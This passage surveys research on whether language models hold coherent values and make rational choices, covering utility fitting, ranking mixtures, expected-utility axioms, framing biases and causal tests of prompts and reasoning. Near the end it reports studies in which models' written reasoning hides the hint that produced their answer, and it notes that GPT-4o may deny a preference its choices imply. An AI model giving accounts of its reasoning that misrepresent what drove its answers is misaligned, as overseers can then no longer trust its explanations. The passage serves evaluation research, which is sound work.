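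The order of the averaged rankings may not reflect principles. At every level of severity, people had rated the violation of physical care as more serious than the violation of loyalty, so a model that judged only how bad each act was would produce much the same order.

Averaging can also destroy a ranking. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which two sets each fit a ranking but their average is a cycle. The average of several mixtures, however, is always another mixture, so averaging can make a model pass the mixture test but can never make it fail.

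### Utilities from pairwise choices

The best-known evidence that models have coherent values relies on averages of this kind. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each outcome x has a utility that varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the researchers estimated both from the choices:

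P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ converts the standardized difference into a probability using the bell curve. If the fitted utilities also predict choices the researchers left out of the fitting, a single scale describes the model's preferences well.

The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%, compared with 25% for random choices. Exchange rates calculated from the utilities implied that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American ones, although the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. If the estimate is right, it shows that a model's values can be coherent and still be bad.

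The two studies seem to disagree, but they measured different things.

| | Mazeika and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 500 very different outcomes | Seven moral violations of roughly similar severity |
| Choices | Ten sampled answers per prompt | First-token probabilities |
| Order of options | Averaged over both orders | Each order tested separately |
| Main test | How many triples form a cycle, and how well utilities predict choices | Whether a whole set of 21 choices is free of cycles |
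| Reasoning | Models answered with a single letter | Switched off |

A set of 35 triples fails if it contains even one cycle, so if 1% of triples formed cycles independently of one another, about 30% of sets would fail. The appendix to the Wasson study lists 39 cycles among 2,100 triples (1.9%). For GPT-5.2, the figure is 2 out of 420 (0.5%). On this measure, the strongest model did about as well as the largest models in the earlier study, even though its choices were probably harder.

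The remaining disagreement is mostly about the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that picks option A in both orders is indifferent between the options, since the prompt doesn't let it call a tie. GPT-4o chose A in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging the two orders counts "always A" as choosing each option 50% of the time, and utilities fitted to the averages predicted choices much better.

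This could also explain some of the reversed rankings. If every pair lists the principles in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first situation will produce a perfect ranking, and the reverse ranking when the tester swaps the situations. The separate sets would then be the misleading ones. Position can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings also changed with the vignettes. A tester should report the result for each order as well as the average, and shouldn't treat an average close to 50% as a preference.

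Some critics think the way researchers ask the questions explains much more. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could strongly affect models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about their moral judgments didn't hold up. Mazeika and colleagues had tried different labels, wordings and languages with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the utilities correlated highly across these variations. Both results can be correct. A model will rank an asteroid strike below a free kayak however the tester labels the options, so a correlation over 500 varied outcomes can stay high even if many close choices change.

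### More than one ranking

Order and wording don't account for all the inconsistency. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models compare every pair of 50 items many times. One task was to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. Even within one prompt and one order, no single ranking with random noise could explain the models' choices.

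Their standard is stricter than a single ranking requires. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. A model that chooses A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time and A over C 55% of the time fails.

A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted new choices better than one ranking did. The mixture standard had seldom fitted in the Wasson study, but that study required it to match the probabilities exactly, while Chawla and colleagues allowed for random guesses and compared only the accuracy of predictions. They suggest that a model contains several coherent sets of values, a bit like a parliament. This would matter to users because each normally sees a single answer, which could reflect a different set of values each time.

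But four of the seven models also needed several rankings for the populations of US cities, which don't involve values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. Needing several rankings can therefore be a sign of confusion. Comparing results on moral questions with results on factual questions of similar difficulty would help a tester judge whether confusion is the cause.

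### Better versions of the same outcome, with and without reasoning

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this on outcomes from the Mazeika study. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most desirable, and kept the 100 sets whose order another model confirmed. The tested model then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. As the version improves, the model should never choose it less often over a given unrelated outcome.

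The researchers ran six of the models both with and without reasoning. "Never falls" is the share of comparisons in which a better version never won less often than a worse one. "Clear rise" is the share with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Clear rise, reasoning off | Clear rise, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
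| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they almost always preferred the better one, so the falls are real contradictions. These contradictions were more common on religion and personal freedom than on protecting life and species. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent either. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in both modes, contrary to the trend Mazeika and colleagues had reported.

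Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes values more coherent. Reasoning reduced contradictions in five of the six models, and by a lot in the GPT-5.4 family. But a model that rejects all seven versions every time also never shows a fall, so it passes without responding to the improvements. Reasoning lowered the share of clear rises in all six models, which suggests that some of the gain came from more all-or-nothing answers. A better test would compare each outcome with alternatives that the model chooses about as often, where an improvement should be visible.

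Reasoning may also change which values a model expresses. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) compares 1,000 answers from GPT-4o with 1,000 from the reasoning model o1-mini on two moral dilemmas. GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever in the trolley problem 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini did so 99.2% of the time. For pushing a man off a footbridge, the rates were 0% for GPT-4o and 40.1% for o1-mini. These are two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Still, a ranking measured with reasoning off may be a poor guide to how a model responds when people use it with reasoning on.

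### Saying no to both questions

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and found that most tended to say "no" whichever way a question was put, so their advice could flip with the wording. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model contradicts itself if it answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. The models also favored doing nothing over acting, more strongly than people do. The researchers suspect that the training that turns a model into a chatbot causes these biases.

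A larger follow-up, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), has two versions of each of its 218 dilemmas, and doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes in the two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver says so, and in the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that consistently chooses to end the deer's suffering will answer yes to "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and no to "Will you stop your friend?"

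| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

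The larger model in each family answered "no" to both less often than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so least, but it often answered "yes" to both, which is just as inconsistent. The rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers selected dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. Across the eight models, the average rate of "no" to both was about 30% on the selected dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the same pool.

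Having the models reason step by step, or state a moral principle before answering, lowered this rate on average. Having them give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the rate, perhaps because they had already committed to doing nothing. Some of the improvement came only from the models shifting to answer "yes" to both questions.

In this design, "no" always means doing nothing, so the test can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no". A tester can separate the two by adding questions in which "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

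### Short answers and long ones

Most of these tests ask for a single word or letter, while people usually read longer answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared short and long answers from five families of small open models. For short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and the researchers worked out which of 301 values, such as honesty and privacy, their choices favored. For long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those based on the values they most preferred. The preferences in the short answers correlated only weakly with those in the long answers. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant modestly improved the match.

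Some of the mismatch probably comes from measuring preferences in two different ways. One method records which action a model chose, and the other records how early a value appeared in a list, where an argument may come first because it is easy to explain. But preferences from lists of 5 arguments also matched poorly with those from lists of 10 or 20, even though the method was the same.

Preferences that are coherent in one format may also have no effect in another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Judges preferred the entry written for an outcome the model ranked highly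 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve. This is evidence against the fitted utilities acting as general motives, but they could still guide a model's advice, because a person can also have strong views about a charity without translating any better for its benefit.

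## Testing whether choices follow from a model's beliefs and values

A model can correctly predict the effects of the clinic's treatment, assign sensible values to them and still recommend the wrong policy. The last step is to calculate the expected utility of each policy and choose the policy with the higher one. Treating everyone is worth 0.70 × 100 − 10 = 60 points per patient, and treating no one is worth 0.55 × 100 = 55, so the clinic should treat everyone.

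A model that compared the raw recovery rates, 48% for treated patients and 70% for untreated patients, would advise against treatment. A model with an unstable trade-off between cost and recovery can give the same advice, because treatment is worthwhile only if its cost is below 15 points.

| Mistake | Treating everyone | Treating no one | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 55 | Treat |
| Uses the raw recovery rates | 48 | 70 | Don't treat |
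| Counts the cost as 20 points | 50 | 55 | Don't treat |
| Calculates correctly, then picks the cheaper policy | 60 | 55 | Don't treat |

Only the last mistake is in the decision itself. To find it, a tester can ask for the model's probabilities and values in separate conversations, calculate each option's expected utility from those answers, and check whether the model chooses the option with the higher one. A model that states 58% and 70% and advises against treatment passes this check, because its error is in the prediction. Yamin and others (2026), cited by Andrews, compared models' probabilities with their decisions and found that the probabilities did not fully explain the choices.

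The options also need checking for ties. When treatment costs 10 points, treating only severe patients is worth 60 points, the same as treating everyone, because a mild patient gains 10 points from treatment. If the cost rises to 12, treating only severe patients is worth 59, treating everyone 58 and treating no one 55, so there is a single right answer.

### The four axioms

The usual argument for ranking actions by expected utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions, or axioms, chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) includes test questions for each axiom.

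| Axiom | Requirement | Test item |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | $100 today or $105 tomorrow? Ask in both orders. |
| Transitivity | Whoever ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C | Compare, two at a time, a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death, and a silence that leads to a death. |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | $20 for certain, or a p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10? Raise p from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. |
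| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both choices doesn't change which is better | $30 or $20? Then a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise. |

The proof constructs the utilities by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, any other outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between those two, and its utility is the gamble's chance of giving the best outcome. By independence, the agent can replace every outcome in an option with its equivalent gamble. The option then reduces to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Its chance of giving the best outcome is the sum of each original outcome's probability times its utility.

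At the clinic, the best outcome is recovering without treatment (100 points) and the worst is failing to recover despite treatment (−10). If we rescale the points so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, recovering with treatment (90 points) has a utility of 100/110, or about 0.91. Treating everyone then has an expected utility of 0.636 and treating no one 0.591, so treating everyone still ranks higher.

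Some of the test items are weaker than the axioms they represent. The continuity item can detect a model that switches back and forth as p rises, but, as Andrews notes, no finite set of choices can violate continuity itself. A model that refuses the gamble at 95% and accepts it at 100% might have switched anywhere in between. The independence item is easy because a 67% chance of $30 is obviously better than a 67% chance of $20. The prompts for these two axioms also tell the model to maximize its money, so they partly test whether it can follow that instruction.

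A harder item uses a pattern related to the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides each chance in the first by four, so independence requires choosing the same prize in both. A tester can use this item without telling the model what to maximize.

### Reasoning helps, but inconsistencies remain

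Tak and colleagues tested small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. The models' choices followed the axioms more often when the models reasoned before answering. In another test, the models chose between a guaranteed amount, from $10 to $100, and a gamble whose expected value was 5% to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B nearly always took the option with the higher expected value. Without reasoning, models' choices often hardly depended on the difference in expected value.

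The axioms don't require people to maximize expected money. A person can satisfy the axioms and still prefer a sure $50,000 to a 60% chance of $100,000, since the first $50,000 may matter more to them than the second. A model that always recommends the option with the higher expected payoff could therefore be consistent and still give that person bad advice.

Qwen3-4B was less consistent about prices. For everyday items such as a mug, its buying price was $7.89 on average, but its selling price was $5.17. A trader could therefore buy an item from the model and sell it back repeatedly, gaining $2.72 each time (a "money pump"). People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay for it. Tak and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful may set a price that seems fair instead of the highest they can get.

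Newer and larger models also contradict themselves about gambles. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment that gave Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 28 pairs of gambles, each with a safer bet for a modest prize and a riskier one for a large prize. The models frequently chose the safer bet but valued the riskier one more highly, and their choices and valuations often disagreed even at the highest reasoning settings. For example, a model might choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $95, yet value the first at $8.50 and the second at $9.50. Psychologists found the same reversal in people in the 1970s.

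Models can respond inconsistently when asked about receiving money themselves. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, it concluded in its written reasoning that it should answer "Indifferent" because an AI can't receive money, but then answered $30. Asking what a particular person should choose, given that person's goals, avoids this problem.

### Gambles with unknown odds

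Tak and colleagues also offered models a choice between two urns of 50 balls. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held an unknown mix. Drawing a red ball from either urn won the same prize. Most of the models nearly always chose the known urn, a much stronger tendency than people show. Olmo3-7B Instruct mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem to have no preference.

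Choosing the known urn once, when red wins, doesn't violate expected utility theory. Someone who thinks the unknown urn is equally likely to favor either color can choose either urn, and someone who suspects it holds fewer red balls should avoid it. A better test adds a second question in which black wins, and makes the prize for the unknown urn slightly larger in both questions, say $33 instead of $30. Whatever someone believes about the unknown urn, the chances of drawing red and black from it add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Someone who chooses the known urn both times therefore turns down, at least once, a larger prize that is at least as likely as the known urn's 50%.

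### Choices under emotional prompts

In the same study, the researchers tried to induce emotions in the model, either by telling it to pretend to feel an emotion or by adding a pattern associated with the emotion to its internal activity. Both methods slightly reduced compliance with the axioms.

Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when told to be even mildly afraid, whatever the bet's expected value. Adding the fear pattern had a more gradual effect. The researchers described the value of winning x dollars as x^ρ, where a lower ρ means more caution. As they strengthened the pattern, ρ fell from about 0.95 to 0.8. If the model weights outcomes by their stated odds, this means a 50% chance of $100 is worth a sure $42 to it, down from $48. The model also needed a larger possible gain to accept a bet with equal chances of winning and losing. The required gain rose from about the size of the possible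 loss to about 1.5 times the loss, so the model would risk losing $10 only if it could win at least about $15.

In one example, the frightened version of Qwen3-4B had to choose between an action that would certainly save one life and another that would save at least three and possibly five. It chose to save one, which no one who wants to save more lives would do. But its written reasoning included debate over whether its role required a fearful answer, so it may have chosen this to follow the prompt. To find out whether emotion distorts a model's advice, a tester can have a worried doctor ask the clinic question without telling the model to share the worry, then check whether the recommendation changes.

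### Checking a whole set of choices

Testing one axiom at a time can miss contradictions that appear only across many choices. De Finetti's theorem solves this problem for probabilities, and Andrews describes two theorems that do the same for choices.

The first, by Sydney Afriat, covers spending. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on rice and beans in each of two weeks, and the prices change.

| | Rice, per kg | Beans, per kg | What the model buys |
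|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 kg of rice, 4 kg of beans |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 kg of rice, 2 kg of beans |

At week 1's prices, the second basket would have left the model $2 to spare at a cost of $8, so choosing the first basket implies that the model preferred it. At week 2's prices, the first basket would have cost $8, but the model chose the second, which implies the opposite preference. No fixed set of preferences in which more food is better explains both choices.

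By Afriat's theorem, some utility function explains all the purchases if and only if they contain no contradiction of this kind, including longer circles through several purchases. To measure how badly a set of purchases fails, testers usually shrink the budgets used to decide which other baskets were affordable, all by the same proportion, until no contradiction remains. The score is the largest share of the budget that achieves this. A set with no contradictions scores 1, and this one scores 0.8 because each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget.

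Yiting Chen and others (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgeting tasks about risk, time, sharing with others and food, and scored how consistent its choices were, with 1 meaning fully consistent. It averaged above 0.997 in all four, better than people in similar experiments. Andrews points out that each task had only two goods and relatively few budgets, so a larger test might reveal more contradictions.

The second theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, covers choices that depend on beliefs as well as values. A model can buy two kinds of contract, one that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and another that pays $1 if it stays dry. The model gets two budgets in separate conversations, with the same information about the weather in both.

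| | Rain contract | Dry contract | Budget | What the model buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 60¢ | 40¢ | $10 | 12 rain, 7 dry |
| Round 2 | 40¢ | 60¢ | $100 | 70 rain, 120 dry |

These purchases pass Afriat's test because the model couldn't afford the second set with its first budget. But they don't fit any single belief about the weather. A buyer who dislikes risk would buy more rain contracts than dry ones in round 1 only if they thought the chance of rain was at least 60%. By the same reasoning, they would make the round 2 purchases only if they thought the chance of dry weather was at least 60%.

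For the general test, the tester compares pairs of payouts, putting the larger one first in each pair. The tester may combine any pairs, as long as each kind of weather and each round appears first as often as it appears second. The tester then divides the price of the first contract in each pair by the price of the second and multiplies the results together. The purchases fit expected utility, with some fixed belief and either dislike of risk or indifference to it, if and only if no such product exceeds 1. In the example, the product is (60/40) × (60/40) = 2.25, so those purchases do not fit. A computer can check all the combinations at once. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had applied this test or a similar one to language models.

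### How closely choices track expected utility

A pass-or-fail verdict gives little information about a model that usually makes the better choice but sometimes slips. Helzner (2026) proposes a graded measure, α, in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(α × expected utility), with utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is 0, the model chooses at random, and as α grows, the model gets closer to always picking the best option. In the clinic example, the expected utilities of the two policies differ by about 0.045 on this scale, so a model with an α of 20 would choose to treat 71% of the time, and one with an α of 100 would do so 99% of the time.

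Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and on gambles with urns. Each model made 300 choices at each of five temperature settings, which control how random its output is. The table shows the estimated change in α per 1-point rise in temperature, with 90% intervals.

| | Insurance claims | Urns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

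GPT-4o's choices tracked expected utility less closely at higher temperatures. On the urns, its α fell from about 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5. The results for Claude are inconclusive. On the insurance claims, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 36 or more, so it would probably have missed one as large as GPT-4o's.

A high α also doesn't show that a model's beliefs are reasonable. The method estimates beliefs and values from the model's choices and its written assessments of the options, and many combinations of beliefs and values fit equally well. In Helzner's simulations, replacing 25 of 50 choices with choices with stated odds narrowed the estimates of the model's values by only 0.8%. Asking the model for its probabilities and values separately gives a tester evidence that the choices alone don't provide.

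### Broader measures of rationality

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025) used questionnaires, reasoning problems and games from six fields, including psychology, economics and game theory, to compare models with published results for people. Advanced models such as GPT-4o were less prone than people to most of the decision biases tested. But most models did worse than people in games that require anticipating another player's moves. People scored 0.72 out of 1 in these games, while the best model, Google's text-bison, scored 0.78 and the smallest, ChatGLM2-6B, scored 0.36.

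The models rated all kinds of activities, including extreme sports, as very risky, but often showed less caution than people when asked whether they would do them. This is weak evidence about real decisions, since a language model can't take part in extreme sports. In several other parts of the benchmark, models describe themselves, and all the models rated their own decision-making style as more rational than people's. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the questionnaires in training.

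An overall score would also mix different meanings of "rational". In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The benchmark rewards betrayal in this case. When the game repeats indefinitely, it rewards the group's total payoff, so cooperation scores higher. Both standards are defensible, but a model that does well on one may do badly on the other.

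Qian and He's *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) is an attempt to separate a model's having the wrong values from its failing to act on the values it has. They measure how much less utility a model's responses achieve than the best available ones. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B judged its own responses and those of the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro against responses that people had preferred, with a win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Llama's responses averaged 0.524 and DeepSeek's averaged 0.643.

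Such gaps, which Qian and He call irrationality, may only mean that Llama can recognize better answers than it can write. A person who prefers a professional's cooking to their own isn't irrational either. For math problems, where the best possible score is 1, Qian and He's measure is just the error rate. A test of decisions should therefore list the options, so the model only has to choose among them.

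### Is expected utility the right standard?

Some decision theorists think caution is reasonable when the odds are unknown. Suppose the clinic's treatment helps half of severe patients recover, and a new drug at the same cost has a recovery rate between 40% and 70%. Expected utility theory requires a single probability, and anyone who uses the midpoint, 55%, will choose the new drug. A doctor who plans for the worst case will compare 40% with 50% and keep the old treatment. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed this rule, known as maxmin expected utility, in 1989. Someone who follows it can choose the known urn for both colors, even for a slightly smaller prize, because either color might be rare in the other urn.

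Andrews replies that testers can check weaker standards in the same way. Researchers have tests for finite sets of choices that allow this kind of caution, and have used them on people's investment decisions. Echenique and Saito also adapt their condition to people whose need for money depends on what happens. The weather purchases could pass that version if, for instance, the buyer needed a small sum more urgently in the rain but had more use for a large one in dry weather.

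The completeness axiom can also be disputed. A doctor may be unable to say whether one extra recovery is worth a particular cost. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that two acceptable options can be impossible to rank. On his account, the Allais choices don't violate independence, because the person hasn't ranked every option. The test by Tak and colleagues counts an answer of "incomparable" as a violation, and Helzner's measure can't represent such an answer because it gives each option a single value.

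Testers can still check whether such answers are consistent. A tester can ask a model to compare two policies, offering "equally good" and "can't rank" as separate answers, then make one policy slightly cheaper and ask again. A model that answered "equally good" should now choose the cheaper policy, while one that answered "can't rank" may still be unable to rank them.

A weaker standard is easier to satisfy, so testers should report how often random choices would pass. They should also set the details of the standard before the test. If they don't specify the range of possible recovery rates for the new drug, a worst-case rule can justify almost any refusal to use the drug.

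## Using causal inference to find what drives a model's answers

A model that recommends treating a clinic patient may be responding to the severity of the illness or to something irrelevant, such as the day of the appointment. Asking the model for its reasons isn't enough to tell which, because those reasons may not be what produced the answer. A tester can instead experiment on the model much as researchers experiment on patients, with a change to the prompt as the treatment and the model's answer as the outcome.

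### Changing one feature of the prompt

In the basic experiment, the tester collects questions and picks one feature to vary. The tester flips a coin to decide whether each prompt includes the feature, and keeps everything else the same. The average effect is the share of "yes" answers with the feature minus the share without it.

The coin flip prevents confounding. In records of ordinary use, people who say they are worried may also have worse symptoms, so a model that recommends treatment to them more often could be responding to the symptoms.

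A tester can also ask a model the same question with and without an added detail in separate conversations, a kind of comparison that is impossible with patients. For example, a tester could write 200 yes/no questions about whether to treat a patient, then add "The appointment is on a Tuesday" to a copy of each.

| | "Yes" with the cue | "No" with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" without the cue | 95 | 5 |
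| "No" without the cue | 35 | 65 |

The model answers "yes" 100 times without the cue and 130 times with it. The net effect is (35 − 5)/200 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Its standard error is √((40/200 − 0.15²)/200), or about 0.03, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.21.

The cue changed 40 answers, a flip rate of 20%. This is higher than the net effect because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the net effect. If 20 answers had changed in each direction, the flip rate would still be 20% but the net effect would be zero. Answers can also change even when the prompt stays the same, so the tester should run the original prompts twice. If rerunning them also changes 20% of the answers, the flip rate is not evidence that the cue matters. The net effect is still evidence, because random changes should go in both directions about equally often.

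Some of the results on values and forecasts came from experiments like this one. For example, moral rankings changed when two options swapped places, and forecasts became less coherent when the user mentioned coffee.

### When an edit changes more than intended

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. The model changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when the researchers swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone. The 14.9% figure is therefore weak evidence of gender bias on its own.

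Every edit is what epidemiologists call a compound treatment, meaning that it changes more than one thing at once. Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the patient's gender and the wording, and models are sensitive to wording. Larger edits have larger effects. With Llama-3.1-8B, rewording 5% of a prompt changed 6% of the answers to one question about patients' care, while rewording 60% changed 14%. The neutral edit should therefore be about as large as the edit being studied.

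They then reexamined a study that had found models' medical advice to be sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. When they compared the effects of these changes with those of neutral edits of matching size, only five of 120 comparisons were significant. All five involved adding expressive language, such as exclamations, and came from the smaller of two Llama models. Checking only for random variation between runs would have been too lenient, because 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded that variation, but 12 of those 14 did not clearly exceed the effect of rewording.

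Gender may still affect the model's answers despite these results. The study had only 100 patient descriptions, and a rewording that slightly changes the meaning can itself change answers, which makes a gender effect harder to detect. The measures in these comparisons also counted changes to "yes" and changes to "no" alike. Suppose a rewording changes 20 of the 200 answers about Tuesday patients to "yes" and another 20 to "no". It would have the same flip rate as the Tuesday cue, although only the cue pushes the model toward treatment.

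When Yang and colleagues measured the direction of the changes, they found a clear bias. Qwen3-32B classified people as professors or nurses from their biographies. Changing a person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce a 50% probability to about 38%. But few cases were close to 50%, so the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did.

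Testers often have another model edit the prompts, which can introduce unintended changes. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to change how polite real users' prompts were, and measured the effect on response length. The two versions of each prompt had an average similarity of 0.932 out of a maximum of 1, but the rewriting could still have changed more than politeness. For example, it could have changed the length of the prompt, which might itself affect the length of the response.

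A tester can check an edit in several ways:

- Compare the two versions for length, tone and added information, preferably with readers who don't know the purpose of the test.
- Write the cue in several ways and see whether the effect stays about the same.
- Add a neutral edit of the same size, and compare net effects as well as flip rates.
- Include one edit that should matter and one that shouldn't. When Yang and colleagues asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's.

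### How much of the effect passes through the written reasoning

A cue can affect a model's answer by changing the reasoning the model writes, or it can bypass that reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the second route as a shortcut from prompt to answer. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect takes each route.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this by mixing prompts and reasoning. The tester runs the prompt with and without the cue and saves the model's reasoning from each run, then pastes each version of the reasoning after each prompt and asks for the answer. The table shows invented results for the Tuesday cue.

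| Share of "yes" answers | Reasoning written without the cue | Reasoning written with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the cue | 50% | 59% |
| Prompt with the cue | 53% | 65% |

The direct effect is 53 − 50 = 3 points, because only the prompt changes. The indirect effect is 59 − 50 = 9 points, because only the reasoning changes. The total effect is 65 − 50 = 15 points, so the remaining 3 points appear only when both change. The share of the effect that passes through the reasoning is 9/15, or 60%, when measured without the cue in the prompt, and (65 − 53)/15, or 80%, when measured with it. Reporting all four figures avoids having to choose between these two shares.

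Mediation is easier to study in models than in people because a tester can set the text of a model's reasoning exactly. Researchers can rarely set a person's thoughts, so they have to assume that nothing else influences both the thoughts and the decision.

Zaman and Srivastava gave models hints toward wrong or randomly chosen answers, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and examined reasoning that never mentioned the hint. In all three small models and on all three sets of questions, a significant part of the professor hint's effect on the answer came through this reasoning. Results varied for other hints and larger models. When the hint was in a metadata tag, Qwen-3-32B's reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

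An indirect effect can be trivial, however. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", pasting it after another prompt reveals the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined how the effect builds up before that point. They chose 40 questions where a hint made a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after each sentence in turn, pasted the text before the cut after a prompt with no hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

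The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the researchers pasted in more sentences, and no single sentence caused the rise. Some of this rise would probably appear without any hint, because they had selected chains that ended in the hinted answer. A comparison with unhinted chains that reached the same answer would help show how much. Another result doesn't depend on that selection, because it covers all the chains they collected. The word "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, was 30% less common when the model had seen a hint.

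### Editing and truncating the reasoning

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it and reworded it. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the model probably didn't depend on the written reasoning. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), early tests of this kind suggested that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, especially in larger models.

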